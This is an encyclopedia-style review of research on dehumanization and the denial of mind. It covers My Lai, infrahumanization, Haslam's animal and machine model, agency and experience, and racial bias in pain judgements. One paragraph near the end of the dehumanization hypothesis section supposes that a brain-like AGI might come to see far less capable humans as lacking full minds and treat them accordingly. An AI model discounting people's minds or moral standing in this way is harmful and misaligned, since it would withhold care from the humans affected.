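# Dehumanization and the denial of mind to exploited human groups

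## What it means to deny that people are fully human or have full minds

Dehumanization means perceiving or representing people as less than fully human. Writers on slavery, colonial rule and genocide have long used the idea to explain how ordinary people could take part in great cruelty, and since the 1970s psychologists have tried to define and measure it. Denial of mind, a closely related idea, means seeing a person or group as less able to think, choose or feel than they are. The English word "dehumanize" goes back at least to 1818, when the Irish poet Thomas Moore applied it in his diary to a boxer's face, according to Kronfeldner (2020) in *Routledge Handbook of Dehumanization*. By 1844 the Quaker missionary James Backhouse was asking how the "almost dehumanized creatures" he had met on his travels might form orderly societies.

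### The killings at My Lai

The My Lai massacre, during the Vietnam War, is one of the cases that gave rise to psychological theories of dehumanization. On March 16, 1968, American soldiers of Charlie Company entered a hamlet expecting an enemy battalion, found old men, women and children, and killed hundreds of them. A court-martial later convicted one officer, Lieutenant William Calley, of murdering at least 22 civilians. According to a psychiatric report quoted in Time's *The Clamor Over Calley* shortly after the verdict, Calley had felt that his victims were "animals with whom one could not speak or reason".

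That line is hard to rely on, because it is a second-hand account of what a man facing a murder charge had felt, and Calley's own testimony does not match it. In *The My Lai Massacre*, the social psychologists Kelman and Hamilton recount that he told the court he had not thought in terms of men, women and children, and had classed everyone there as enemy soldiers. Enemy soldiers are people, and they are dangerous partly because they can plan. Eyewitnesses also described rage and talk of revenge; the company had held a funeral for one of its sergeants the day before. Private Paul Meadlo cried while he fired on the villagers, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that he was shooting animals. Time also described an unofficial "mere gook" rule, under which military courts sometimes gave Vietnamese lives less weight. Courts could do this without anyone claiming that Vietnamese people were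 unable to reason.

### Four attitudes under one word

Someone who says that the soldiers dehumanized the villagers may mean that the soldiers denied that the villagers were human, denied that they had certain mental capacities, denied them moral standing, or simply hated them. To have moral standing is to count as someone whose interests and consent matter for their own sake. Kronfeldner (2024), in *The mirage of a “paradox” of dehumanization*, separates three senses of "human" that correspond to the three denials: belonging to the human group, having the capacities typical of its members, and having moral standing, for instance human rights. Hatred is listed separately because critics suspect that much of what researchers have recorded as dehumanization is plain dislike, and researchers can't test this without distinguishing the two.

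The philosopher David Livingstone Smith treats the denial of humanity as all or nothing. In his view, perpetrators believe that their victims have a subhuman essence, which they inherit and can never lose. Most psychologists instead treat the denial as a matter of degree and study how people judge some humans to be less humanlike than others. In *‘They’re Not True Humans’*, Phillips argues that people have one concept of humanity that is descriptive and another that depends on moral character, so they can accept that a serial killer is biologically human and still say that he is not truly human. None of these judgements amounts to hostility by itself. The owner of a family dog knows that the dog is not human, but loves it, believes that it feels pain, and would try to protect it. The dog is not a person whom the owner has misclassified, so the example shows only that judging something not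 to be human is separate from thinking it fair to harm.

Researchers in this field distinguish two broad kinds of mental capacity: agency, the perceived capacity to plan, reason and act on purpose, and experience, the perceived capacity to feel things such as pain, fear, hunger and joy. According to the psychiatric report on Calley, he felt that one could not reason with the villagers. This is a denial of agency, but the quoted words do not address whether he thought they could suffer. People can also underrate the minds of those they are fond of. The psychologist Susan Fiske has described a "pitying" form of dehumanization directed at elderly and disabled people, whom others see as warm but incompetent. A man who makes every decision for his disabled sister may badly underestimate her judgement while loving her and never doubting that she is human. A low estimate of someone's mental capacities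 can also be accurate. Adults credit children with fewer of the higher mental capacities, and *A Process Account of Dehumanization* (2026) points out that a questionnaire that counts such capacities could make it look as if adults dehumanize children.

People can recognize that someone has a mind and still deny them moral standing. An interrogator who hurts a prisoner to make him talk relies on the prisoner's ability to feel pain, understand a threat and decide to answer. But he refuses to let the pain count against what he is doing. The philosopher Adrienne de Ruiter considers this refusal the core of dehumanization. In her account, the perpetrator sees that the victim has feelings but fails to treat them as a reason against mistreatment.

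People can dislike someone and still think highly of his mind. A politician may think a rival is the most cunning person in the country and loathe him more for it. He would also call the rival a cheat or a traitor, words that make little sense for anything other than a human being.

Perpetrators often combine these attitudes in ways that look inconsistent unless the attitudes are distinguished. In Paraguay in the 1960s and 1970s, men who attacked the Aché people called them "rabid rats" and thought they lacked reason, but also sold Aché girls into prostitution. The genocide scholar Leo Kuper remarked in 1989 that selling the girls was hard to reconcile with calling the Aché rats. Kronfeldner answers that a seller can know that a girl belongs to the human species and still regard her as deficient in reason or without rights. She adds that dehumanization can occur in how people treat others,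 how they talk about them or what they think of them, and that none of these determines the others. Some philosophers use the word only for the treatment, while psychologists generally use it for the thought, which is the hardest to observe and which they must infer from what people say and do.

Scholars also disagree about how denying a group's humanity is connected to denying its moral standing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dehumanization* (2025) describes three positions. The first is that people see a group as less than human and then stop caring about its interests. The second is that people exclude a group from moral concern and then come to see it as less human. The third, held by De Ruiter and others, is that neither comes first, because dehumanizing someone consists in withholding moral concern from them. The disagreement matters for research because, if the third position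 is right, an experiment that found dehumanization reducing moral concern would not have found a link between two separate things.

### Ingroups, outgroups and ways of detecting the denial

The typical study compares how much humanity or mind people attribute to their own group, which psychologists call the ingroup, with how much they attribute to a group they do not belong to, called an outgroup.

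Researchers distinguish explicit from implicit measures and blatant from subtle dehumanization, and readers easily confuse the two distinctions. With an explicit measure, researchers ask participants directly for a judgement. With an implicit measure, they infer the judgement from something else, such as how participants react to paired words and pictures. Blatant dehumanization is the open and conscious rating of a group as less than fully human. Subtle dehumanization is a denial that researchers infer from the traits or emotions people assign to a group, without their saying that it is less human. The psychologists Nour Kteily and Alexander Landry propose that a measure is blatant to the extent that an ordinary person would readily recognize what it is for.

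Whether a measure is explicit or implicit is independent of whether it is subtle or blatant. A questionnaire item about how strongly members of some nation feel nostalgia is explicit, because participants knowingly report their views. It is also subtle, because few participants would guess that the researcher regards nostalgia as an emotion people think unique to humans, and is looking for signs that they deny it to outsiders. The Ascent scale, a 0 to 100 rating of how "evolved" a group is that Kteily and colleagues introduced in *The Ascent of Man* (2015), is explicit and blatant. Goff and colleagues (2008) used implicit tasks, in which American participants reacted to words and images connected with Black people or with apes, and found some evidence that people associated the two, an association that would be as blatant as any if a participant stated it aloud.

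"Implicit" has another ambiguity, because it can describe either the indirect method alone or a thought the person is unaware of. Goff and colleagues made the stronger claim that the association can operate outside awareness. Other researchers who used indirect tasks did not make that claim, and an indirect result does not by itself show that the thought behind it is unconscious.

### From massacres to everyday life

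The early theorists of dehumanization were trying to explain atrocities. In 1973, Kelman started with what he called sanctioned massacres, in which soldiers or paramilitaries kill defenseless civilians during an official campaign. He thought the evidence was a poor fit for the obvious explanation that the killers are sadists or full of hate. Kelman and Hamilton cite the philosopher Hannah Arendt's report that the Nazis tried to weed out men who took physical pleasure in killing, and her judgement that Adolf Eichmann, who helped to organize the Holocaust, felt no passionate hatred of Jews. Kelman thought the push toward killing came mainly from policy, so he asked what weakens the restraints that normally hold people back.

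Kelman named three processes. Authorization makes people feel that the choice is not theirs. At My Lai, for example, superiors measured success by the number of enemy dead, and soldiers commonly counted any Vietnamese person they killed as an enemy. Routinization breaks the work into small, familiar steps that leave little occasion for moral questions. Dehumanization excludes the victims from the beings to whom moral rules apply. Kelman thought it does this by stripping them of identity and community. Identity is standing as a distinct individual who can make choices and is entitled to live his or her own life. Community is membership in a network of people who care for one another and respect one another's rights. In the terms used above, identity combines agency with moral standing, and community is mostly a matter of moral standing, so Kelman's concept of dehumanization already involves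 the denial of both.

Kelman and Hamilton hold that hatred contributes to massacres indirectly, mainly by dehumanizing the victims. They argue that much of the anger at the scene results from the killing and gives the killers a way to explain what they are doing. They also describe a loop in which people who take part in a massacre come to believe that the victims are subhuman, because nothing else would justify the killing. The theory is a plausible account of My Lai, but it rests on testimony and historical reports, with no measurement of what the killers believed beforehand. It also has to allow for considerable variation, since several men in the same company, under the same officer, refused to shoot.

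The psychologist Albert Bandura took the idea, which had been used to explain massacres, and applied it to the individual conscience. He argued that people ordinarily restrain themselves by condemning their own bad conduct, and that moral disengagement is how they switch off that self-condemnation. One way they do this is to stop seeing victims as persons with feelings and hopes. Haslam, in *Dehumanization* (2006), cites two supporting findings. In a 1975 laboratory experiment by Bandura and colleagues, participants treated people more harshly when those people had been dehumanized. Children who scored high on moral disengagement overall were also more aggressive and expected to feel less guilt.

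Susan Opotow's theory of moral exclusion (1990) is broader. Moral exclusion places people outside the boundary within which moral values, rules and considerations of fairness apply. It ranges from genocide to indifference toward other people's suffering. Conflict encourages it, as does feeling no connection with the people concerned. Opotow treats dehumanization as only one of its extreme forms, so a group can lose its moral standing without anyone thinking that its members are animals. Milder forms include patronizing others as irrational or childlike, and focusing on efficiency and procedure while forgetting whom the procedure affects.

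Around 2000, Jacques-Philippe Leyens and colleagues began to study infrahumanization, which means crediting an outgroup with fewer of the emotions thought to be unique to humans. They reported it even between groups that were not in conflict. Haslam then proposed that people dehumanize others in two ways, by likening them to animals or to machines, and argued that both are part of everyday life. By 2020, the list of supposed targets had grown to include cyclists, artists, doctors and people with particularly wide faces, as Over (2020) noted in *Falsifying the dehumanisation hypothesis*.

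The psychologist Paul Bloom complains that the widened notion now seems to cover almost any case of thinking badly of someone, and a concept that broad cannot explain much about massacres. Some researchers in the field have drawn a similar lesson without giving up the concept. *Darker Demons of Our Nature* calls for a return to studying open and conscious denials of humanity, arguing that these predict aggressive attitudes and behavior beyond what subtle dehumanization and dislike predict.

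### The dehumanization hypothesis

Behind most of this work stands a general idea that Over states as two linked claims:

1. People who harm members of another group perceive them as similar to non-human entities, or as less than human.
2. This perception makes harm to those victims more likely.

The claim that people deny humanity or mind to a group needs different evidence from the claim that this denial contributes to harm. For the first, researchers have to show that people are not just insulting the group or rating it low on everything pleasant. For the second, they have to show that the denial plays a part in causing the harm. The first claim could be true and the second false if perpetrators adopt the denial only afterwards, as an excuse. *To what extent is research on infrahumanization confounded by intergroup preference?* (2025) notes that the support for blatant dehumanization comes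 mainly from the historical record, especially propaganda, while the support for subtle forms comes mainly from laboratories. Findings about one do not automatically apply to the other. A propagandist who calls people "rats" may be choosing the worst insult available, and crediting foreigners with slightly less nostalgia, as a student might in a laboratory study, is far from being willing to kill them.

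Over doubts both claims. She argues against the second that seeing a group as less than human is neither necessary nor sufficient for harm, since people attack outgroups for supposed disloyalty, cunning or spite, which are human faults, and people cherish their pets. These examples refute any version of the claim that says dehumanization always leads to harm or always lies behind it. They are weaker evidence against the modest version, which says that dehumanization raises the chance of harm in some circumstances, as smoking raises the chance of lung cancer although many smokers never get it and some non-smokers do. Defenders of the hypothesis have replied that the link is probabilistic and depends on many other conditions. Over answers that it is too early to look for such conditions if the concept itself is flawed, and that existing studies fail to distinguish dehumanization from stereotyping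 and prejudice. She asks the defenders to say in advance what result would prove them wrong, which is a fair demand that applies to the first claim before the second.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be a system able to learn and do the full range of intellectual work that people do. The same two claims bear on such a system if its designers model its learning and motivation on the human brain and give it some version of human social instincts. In people, those instincts support both sympathy for some people and the failure to feel it for others, so this kind of AGI might come to see far less capable humans as lacking full minds and treat them accordingly.

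## Subtle dehumanization: denied emotions, and people likened to animals or machines

Most laboratory evidence for subtle dehumanization comes from studies in which participants say which emotions or personality traits are typical of a group. Much of the debate about these studies is over whether dislike alone would produce the same answers.

### Emotions thought unique to humans

Most people believe that a dog can be frightened, but few believe that it can feel nostalgic. Infrahumanization theory starts from this distinction. People generally think that other animals share emotions such as fear, anger, happiness and surprise, which psychologists call primary, but that only humans have emotions such as hope, guilt, remorse and nostalgia, which psychologists call secondary. According to research that Haslam reviews, people also tend to believe that secondary emotions involve more thought,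 develop later in childhood and reveal more about a person's morals. The theory concerns only what people believe, so it doesn't matter whether animals really lack these emotions.

Leyens and colleagues (2000) proposed in *The emotional side of prejudice* that people associate secondary emotions mainly with their ingroup and may deny them to outgroups. In early tests, participants chose the emotions that best described each group. In many later ones, they used a slider to rate how strongly a typical member of each group feels each emotion. Researchers count it as infrahumanization if participants credit the ingroup with more secondary emotions than the outgroup, but not more primary ones.

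People who dislike a group may well think its members feel little hope or compassion, so a study that tests only pleasant secondary emotions could simply be measuring favoritism. But dislike gives people no obvious reason to think a group feels fewer unpleasant emotions. Leyens and colleagues (2001), in *Psychological essentialism and the differential attribution of uniquely human emotions*, therefore tested both kinds. Members of high-status and low-status groups credited their own group with more of the pleasant secondary emotions. In a second study, participants also credited their own group with more of the unpleasant ones, such as melancholy and resignation. Leyens and colleagues argued that favoritism alone could not explain this.

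The weak point in the argument is that an unpleasant emotion can still reflect well on the person who feels it. A man who feels remorse after hurting a friend is suffering, but most people would think worse of him if he felt nothing. Enock, Tipper and Over (2021) point out in *Intergroup preference, not dehumanization, explains social biases in emotion attribution* that earlier studies relied on such unpleasant emotions. Participants who disliked a group would therefore have a reason to deny its members remorse, even if they did not see them as less human.

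They tested this in thirteen experiments with 1,690 participants. Six used the customary kinds of emotion, and the results partly matched the theory. Participants rated four of the six outgroups, including Muslims rated by Christians, lower on both pleasant and unpleasant secondary emotions, but also lower on some primary ones. In six more experiments, the researchers replaced the unpleasant emotions with antisocial ones, some treated as uniquely human (arrogance, contempt, scorn and schadenfreude) and others as shared with animals (hostility, irritation, anger and disgust). Participants credited outgroups with less of the kind emotions and more of the antisocial ones, whether or not the emotions were uniquely human. The last experiment found the same pattern between groups that the researchers had created, which had no history of hostility.

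In *To what extent is research on infrahumanization confounded by intergroup preference?*, Bunce and colleagues estimated how many earlier studies have this problem. They had 600 people rate 250 emotion words, with 200 judging how uniquely human each emotion is, 200 how pleasant it is, and 200 how kind a person who often feels it is likely to be. By these ratings, 121 of 152 studies used secondary emotions that seemed kinder than the primary ones. The criterion was generous, since a study could count even if the imbalance affected only its pleasant or only its unpleasant words, but the average imbalance was substantial. It came from the earlier researchers' choice of words, because across all 250 words the more uniquely human emotions seemed, if anything, slightly less kind.

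Bunce and colleagues then showed in an experiment that the choice of emotion words can change the result. They asked 140 right-wing Christians in the UK to rate Christians and Muslims on two sets of emotions from earlier studies. With the least balanced set, participants gave Christians an average of 70 out of 100 on secondary emotions and Muslims 61, while the two groups scored almost the same on primary emotions. This is the standard infrahumanization result. With the best-balanced set, Christians scored about 67 and Muslims 62 on secondary emotions, and about 66 and 61 on primary ones. Participants credited Muslims with somewhat less emotion overall, but the gap was no wider for the uniquely human emotions. This was a single experiment on one pair of groups, but it shows that including unpleasant emotions does not rule out dislike as an explanation.

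### Haslam's two senses of humanness

Infrahumanization theory defines humanness by contrast with animals. Haslam argued in 2006 that people also have another idea of humanness, based on traits they consider typical of humans or fundamental to them, even if other animals share those traits. Curiosity may be a basic part of being human even though cats are curious, just as wings are central to being a bird even though bats and insects have them. Haslam called these human nature traits and distinguished them from uniquely human traits, which separate people from other animals.

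The distinction rests on ratings by ordinary people. In three studies, Haslam and colleagues asked participants how far each personality trait on a list is exclusively human, and how far it is an aspect of human nature. The two sets of ratings were either unrelated or negatively related, which suggests that people have more than one idea of humanness. Participants rated traits such as "analytical", "artistic" and "absentminded" high as uniquely human, and thought that they develop late and are far from universal. They rated traits such as "curious", "emotional" and "passionate" high as human nature, and thought that these appear early, exist across cultures and lie deep in a person's character.

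A trait can therefore be high on both dimensions, on one or on neither. Enock, Flavell and colleagues (2021) give examples of each in *No convincing evidence outgroups are denied uniquely human characteristics*. They asked 30 people how far 60 traits apply to humans compared with other species and compared with robots. They used the comparison with robots to measure human nature, because Haslam holds that the traits people see as fundamental to humans also distinguish them from machines.

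| What the trait distinguishes humans from | Desirable examples | Undesirable examples |
|---|---|---|
| Both animals and robots | cultured, open-minded | corrupt, arrogant |
| Animals but not robots | knowledgeable, sophisticated | superficial |
| Robots but not animals | curious, warm | impulsive, aggressive |
| Neither animals nor robots | calm, helpful | inflexible, submissive |

In Haslam's model, each kind of denial produces its own form of dehumanization. People who deny a group uniquely human traits liken its members to animals and see them as coarse, unintelligent, childish and ruled by appetite. A settler who calls the local people savages is dehumanizing them in this way. People who deny a group human nature traits liken its members to machines and see them as cold, rigid, passive and interchangeable. A surgeon who thinks of a patient only as a faulty heart valve comes close to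 this. Haslam associates the animal-like form with disgust and contempt and thinks it is most typical of relations between ethnic groups. He associates the machine-like form with indifference and finds it in complaints about modern medicine and technology.

These dimensions do not correspond exactly to agency and experience. Haslam counts reasoning and self-control, which belong to agency, as uniquely human, but he places acting from one's own will under human nature, along with emotion and warmth. A finding that people liken a group to machines therefore does not show which mental capacities they doubt the group has.

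The model also covers groups that nobody persecutes. In an implicit task, Loughnan and Haslam found that participants linked artists more with animals and with human nature traits, and businesspeople more with robots and with uniquely human traits. Haslam takes this as a sign that people subtly dehumanize even groups they have no prejudice against. A simpler reading is that participants stereotype artists as spontaneous and businesspeople as controlled.

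### Studies of ethnic and national groups

The same ambiguity affects *Attributing human uniqueness and human nature to cultural groups* (Bain, Park and colleagues, 2009), which extended the model across cultures. Anglo-Australian and ethnic Chinese participants attributed characteristics to Australians and to Chinese people. One study covered values and traits (200 participants), and another covered emotions (151 participants). Participants also rated for themselves how uniquely human each characteristic was and how much it belonged to human nature. In a third study, with 54 participants, Bain and colleagues found similar results using an implicit method.

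According to Enock and colleagues' summary, both Chinese and Anglo-Australian participants tended to attribute less human nature to Chinese people and fewer uniquely human qualities to Anglo-Australians. If a lower score means dehumanization, each group of participants dehumanized its own group in one respect and the other group in another. Enock and colleagues suggest that shared stereotypes fit the answers better than dehumanization does. This is plausible because people often accept a familiar caricature of their own nation but seldom regard themselves as less than human.

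Andrighetto and colleagues (2014) studied Italians' willingness to help after earthquakes in Haiti and Japan. According to Enock and colleagues, participants likened Haitians to animals and Japanese people to machines, and each form of dehumanization was associated with less willingness to help. Haslam's model would explain why people might withhold help from two groups they see so differently. But people also help less when they think badly of someone, so the result is hard to interpret unless the study measured humanness separately from how flattering the traits were.

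Ideas of humanness also vary between cultures. In *Folk conceptions of humanness*, Bain, Vaes and colleagues asked 315 Australians, Italians and Chinese people to describe in their own words what is human. The three groups named different characteristics and gave the two dimensions different weight. A list of "human" traits from one country may therefore measure something else in another.

### How dislike can produce a dehumanization score

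In a hypothetical example of the scoring, a woman rates her own town and a neighboring town from 0 to 100 on four traits that people consider uniquely human. She dislikes the neighbors but thinks they are just as human as anyone else.

| Trait | Own town | Neighboring town |
|---|---|---|
| Cultured | 70 | 50 |
| Open-minded | 70 | 50 |
| Corrupt | 30 | 50 |
| Arrogant | 30 | 50 |

The simplest dehumanization score is the average rating for the ingroup minus the average for the outgroup. Suppose a woman rates her own town and a neighboring town on only two traits, "cultured" and "open-minded", and her town averages 70 and the neighboring town 50. The score is 20, and a researcher would conclude that she denies the neighbors uniquely human traits. If the questionnaire also includes two traits on which her town averages 30 and the neighboring town 50, both towns average 50 overall and the score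 is 0.

Many researchers add traits that animals share and check that the gap appears only for the uniquely human ones. This check fails if only the uniquely human list is lopsided. Suppose the shared traits are "calm", "curious", "inflexible" and "stupid", and she again gives her own town 70 for each desirable trait and 30 for each undesirable one, and gives the neighbors 50 for every trait. The gap on shared traits is 0, so the 20-point gap on "cultured" and "open-minded" looks like a specific denial of humanity. By contrast, someone who thought the neighbors had less of every uniquely human quality, including the bad ones, would get a positive score on the balanced list too.

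### The dispute over undesirable traits

Enock and colleagues argue that much of the evidence for Haslam's model has this flaw, an argument that is part of Over's wider case against the dehumanization hypothesis. They collected ratings of how well traits distinguish humans from animals, and "corrupt" and "cynical" came at the top alongside "cultured". They then ran seven experiments, each with 130 participants, using desirable and undesirable traits that had been rated equally human. Three experiments compared supporters and opponents of Brexit. In the one that used traits distinguishing humans from animals, participants rated the two sides about the same overall, but rated their own side higher on the desirable traits and the other side higher on the undesirable ones. The results were similar for traits that distinguish humans from robots.

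The remaining four experiments added traits that animals or robots share, and asked about immigrants and people with criminal convictions. For the experiments on immigrants, the researchers recruited only right-wing supporters of Brexit, to give dehumanization a good chance of appearing. The desirability of the traits again made the largest difference. Yet in every experiment where participants gave Ascent ratings, they placed the outgroup lower than their own group, so open ratings of humanness and trait ratings produced different results for the same groups.

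The title's "no convincing evidence" is more accurate than the paper's stronger statements that there was no evidence at all. When the researchers pooled the animal-related experiments on immigrants and criminals (260 participants), the ingroup's advantage differed significantly between uniquely human and shared traits, and was probably larger for the uniquely human ones. They dismiss this because the ingroup scored higher on both, but favoritism combined with a little dehumanization would be expected to produce a wider gap on uniquely human traits. The effect was small, with a partial eta squared (a measure of effect size) of 0.04, against 0.33 for the effect of desirability.

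The choice of words is also a problem for their own design. The undesirable traits shared with animals included "uncultured", "unrefined" and "unsophisticated", and participants rated immigrants higher than UK nationals on that set. In Haslam's model, seeing people as uncultured and unrefined means likening them to animals. But dislike would explain the same ratings, so they cannot show whether participants likened immigrants to animals or only disliked them.

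Vaes (2023), in *Dehumanization after all*, replied with two experiments on how UK residents see immigrants and UK nationals. Each participant rated all sixty traits on how typical they were of each group, how desirable they were, and how human they were. One experiment measured humanness by comparison with other species and the other by comparison with robots. Vaes then calculated whether the traits each participant thought typical of a group tended to be ones they also thought more human, after controlling for desirability.

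The link was more positive for UK nationals than for immigrants in both experiments. The difference was moderate for traits that distinguish humans from animals (d = 0.68, measured in standard deviations) and small for traits that distinguish humans from robots (d = 0.28). Participants also described immigrants more favorably than UK nationals, probably because most participants were left-wing. This is strong evidence that general dislike of immigrants did not produce the result, so Enock and colleagues' explanation cannot cover every case.

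It is less clear that the result shows a denial of humanity. Vaes used each participant's own ratings of how human the traits were, while Enock and colleagues used ratings from a separate group of people. In earlier experiments, Paladino and Vaes found that people judge a trait to be more human when they learn it is typical of their ingroup. Participants in Vaes's study could therefore have rated traits as human because they thought them typical of British people. The effect was also stronger for undesirable traits, because participants tended to see their own group's faults as human faults. Someone who says "we complain a lot, but that's only human" is excusing his own group and doesn't necessarily think immigrants are less human.

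Stereotypes could also have contributed, since controlling for desirability does not remove them. A participant who thinks of immigrants as energetic, trusting and genuine, and of the British as cynical and superficial, would assign the more uniquely human traits to the British while thinking better of immigrants. And in both sets of experiments, participants rated how typical a trait was of a group, not whether its members were capable of it. Someone can believe that immigrants are not typically cynical without doubting that they have the mental capacity for cynicism.

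## Which mental capacities are denied, and what makes people overlook a mind

Other researchers ask people directly which mental capacities they think someone has. The best-known example is a web survey that compared humans with animals, a robot and God.

### The survey behind agency and experience

In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) analyzed 2,399 questionnaires from 2,040 people. Each questionnaire had one question, such as which of two characters is more capable of feeling pain, repeated for all 78 pairs of 13 characters. Seven were living humans, including a fetus, a five-month-old baby, a man in a persistent vegetative state and the respondent. The rest were a frog, a family dog, a chimpanzee, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. Eighteen versions of the questionnaire covered mental capacities, and six covered personal judgements, such as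 which character the respondent would rather save from destruction.

The researchers averaged the answers to give each character one score for each capacity. They then used principal components analysis to combine capacities whose scores rose and fell together across the characters into a few underlying dimensions. Two dimensions, experience and agency, accounted for 97% of the variation. Experience included hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and joy, while agency included self-control, morality, memory, planning and thought. Respondents credited the baby and the dog with experience but little agency, and God with agency but little experience.

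The two dimensions were related to different moral judgements. Respondents thought a character who had caused a death deserved more punishment the more agency it had (r = 0.82, against 0.22 for experience). They said it would be more painful to harm a character with more experience (r = 0.85, against 0.26 for agency). Someone seen as able to plan but not to feel could therefore lose protection from harm and still be blamed when something goes wrong.

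These correlations rest on 13 characters, so one unusual character, such as God, could strongly influence them. None of the characters belonged to a group that the respondents were likely to look down on. People may not use the same dimensions to compare their own nation with another as they use to distinguish a frog from a robot.

### Two dimensions or three

The division between experience and agency is less clean than its later popularity suggests. Before the researchers separated the two dimensions, the larger one accounted for 88% of the variation and the smaller one for 8%, so the characters differed mostly in how much mind they were judged to have. *Supporting Online Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) shows that hunger belongs almost entirely to experience (0.97, against 0.15 for agency) and self-control almost entirely to agency (0.97, against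 0.18). But thought is nearly as closely tied to experience (0.68) as to agency (0.73), and consciousness and pride are about evenly divided.

Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, objected that respondents in the original survey compared characters on one capacity at a time. That method can show how people rank beings, but not which capacities people think belong together. Weisman and colleagues instead had each participant rate a single being on 40 capacities. In one study, 405 people judged either a beetle or a robot. In another, 431 people judged one of 21 entities, ranging from a stapler to an adult human.

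The ratings fell into three groups each time. The researchers called one group "body", which covered capacities such as hunger, pain and fear. Guilt, pride, embarrassment and telling right from wrong formed "heart", and seeing, remembering, communicating and making choices formed "mind". Each group mixes agency with experience. Weisman and colleagues also repeated the 2007 survey with 248 people, using its original method, and found the same two dimensions. The 2007 result does replicate, so the disagreement is about what the survey measured.

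Malle (2019), in *How Many Dimensions of Mind Perception Really Are There?*, also found three dimensions, but grouped the capacities differently. In his first study, 148 students each rated one of 16 agents, including a robot, a rabbit and a large company, on 28 capacities. One dimension, Affect, resembled experience. The other two divided what Gray and colleagues had called agency. Moral and Mental Regulation covers deliberating, choosing, holding values and feeling shame, while Reality Interaction covers perceiving, knowing, remembering and communicating. A second study with 415 people and 54 capacities gave much the same result, although some of Malle's samples suggested as many as five dimensions.

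The split within agency matters most for the study of dehumanization. An employer can rely every day on a worker's memory and grasp of instructions and still believe that the worker has no self-control and cannot tell right from wrong. A questionnaire that averaged all these capacities into one agency score could miss that denial. Weisman and colleagues suggest that likening people to animals exaggerates the body at the expense of the heart or mind, and that likening them to machines exaggerates the mind. Both proposals are reasonable, but none of these studies compared ingroups with outgroups.

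### Whether people who see less agency also see less experience

The 2007 survey can't settle this. Its statistical method forced the two dimensions to be uncorrelated, and its analysis averaged ratings across respondents, so it could not show whether a person who gave a character little agency also gave it little experience. Malle ran a version of his analysis that allowed the dimensions to correlate. Affect was only weakly related to Moral and Mental Regulation (r = 0.21) and to Reality Interaction (r = 0.18), so people who credited an agent with less self-control had only a weak tendency to credit it with less feeling. Part of this correlation presumably comes from comparing things as different as rabbits and companies.

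In *Moral Typecasting*, Gray and Wegner (2009) predicted, by contrast, that those who seem less responsible for their actions should seem more able to suffer. They argue that people understand a moral event as involving an agent, who does good or harm, and a patient, who receives it, and tend to keep each person in one of these roles.

In one study, 60 people read either about Matthew, who has a severe intellectual disability, or about Chris, who does not. On a seven-point scale, they rated Matthew less responsible than Chris for his good and bad deeds (4.25 versus 5.54) but more capable of pain and pleasure (5.83 versus 4.28). Chris's score for pain and pleasure is oddly low, because hardly anyone doubts that an ordinary man can feel pain. Participants were probably rating how sensitive each man seemed.

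The theory also predicts that heroes and villains will both seem insensitive to pain. In the last study, Gray and Wegner asked 83 people to divide imaginary pills between pairs of well-known or ordinary people. For about half of the participants, the pills caused a few minutes of pain. These participants gave the most pain to the serial killer Ted Bundy, but they also gave more to Mother Teresa and the Dalai Lama than to a teacher and a radiology technician. One participant wrote of the Dalai Lama, "With all he's done, I figure he can take the pain." Some participants may instead have assumed that a saint would volunteer to suffer in someone else's place.

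Typecasting applies to doing good and evil, not to agency in general. In an experiment with 103 people, a man named Jeffrey persuaded his colleague Michael either to leave a restaurant without paying or to book particular flights. In both cases, participants thought Jeffrey had acted more intentionally than Michael. They then read that both men had tripped and scraped their hands, and they thought Michael felt more pain than Jeffrey only if Jeffrey had persuaded him to leave without paying. Typecasting therefore gives no reason to expect people to think that someone who is bad at planning is especially sensitive.

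The theory's claim about pain also has weaker evidence than its other half. FORRT's replication database entry, *Moral typecasting*, lists one successful replication, from the large Many Labs 2 project of 2018. Participants held an adult who harmed a baby more responsible than a baby who harmed an adult (d = 0.95, compared with 0.80 originally). Most people would agree with that whether or not typecasting exists, and the result concerns responsibility, not pain. In *A Registered Replication Report of Moral Typecasting Effect*, Xiao judged the original studies too small and criticized their reliance on single rating scales.

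### Race, hardship and judgements of pain

American research on race has mostly found that people expect low-status groups to feel less pain, which is evidence against the idea that people generally think the powerless are more sensitive. In *Racial Bias in Perceptions of Others' Pain*, Trawalter, Hoffman and Waytz (2012) asked 240 White Americans how much pain they would feel in 18 situations, such as getting a paper cut or slamming a hand in a car door. Participants then gave the same ratings for a Black or a White person in a photograph, and expected the Black person to feel less pain (d = 0.51).

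The researchers found a similar difference among 35 Black participants, and again when they showed 60 people racially ambiguous faces that they had labelled either Black or White. Neither explicit nor implicit measures of racial attitudes predicted the size of the bias, so dislike is a less likely explanation here than in many studies of emotions and traits.

Several of these experiments were small, however, and in some the difference appeared only after the researchers adjusted for how much pain participants expected to feel themselves. In another experiment, with 43 nurses and nursing students, the difference was statistically significant only when the researchers excluded 13 people who had guessed the hypothesis.

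In *Children's racial bias in perceptions of others' pain*, Dore, Hoffman and colleagues (2014) found a weak form of the bias in American children at age 7 and a clear one by age 10. In *Racial bias in pain assessment and treatment recommendations*, Hoffman, Trawalter and colleagues (2016) surveyed 222 White medical students and residents and linked the bias to false beliefs about biology, of a kind that doctors had already held under slavery. *Misunderstanding of race as biology has deep negative biological and social consequences* (Lujan and DiCarlo, 2024) reports that 40% of the first- and second-year students in that survey believed that Black people have thicker skin.

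Trainees who held more of these beliefs rated a Black patient's pain lower than a White patient's and recommended less accurate treatment. Those who did not hold them rated the Black patient's pain higher and showed no bias in their treatment recommendations. The study is therefore better evidence that particular beliefs distort judgements of pain than that all White trainees underestimate Black patients' pain.

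*Racial biases, facial trustworthiness, and resting heart rate variability* (2024) reports that medical students recognized pain more slowly in Black faces, rated it as less intense and were less likely to offer treatment. The paper describes the bias in pain perception as well replicated. *Learning to Unveil* (2026) cites studies in clinics, which often find that staff underestimate and undertreat Black patients' pain. These low estimates are inaccurate, since *How Pain-Related Facial Expressions Are Evaluated* (Dildine, Amir and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence that Black people experience more pain in laboratory tests.

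The pattern varies. *Race and gender biases in assessing pain intensity and medication needs* (2024) found that Chinese observers gave their lowest pain ratings to East Asian sufferers. The researchers had expected this, because earlier work suggested that East Asians tend to show pain openly only when it becomes unbearable. People can therefore underestimate pain in their own group because of their beliefs about how its members express it.

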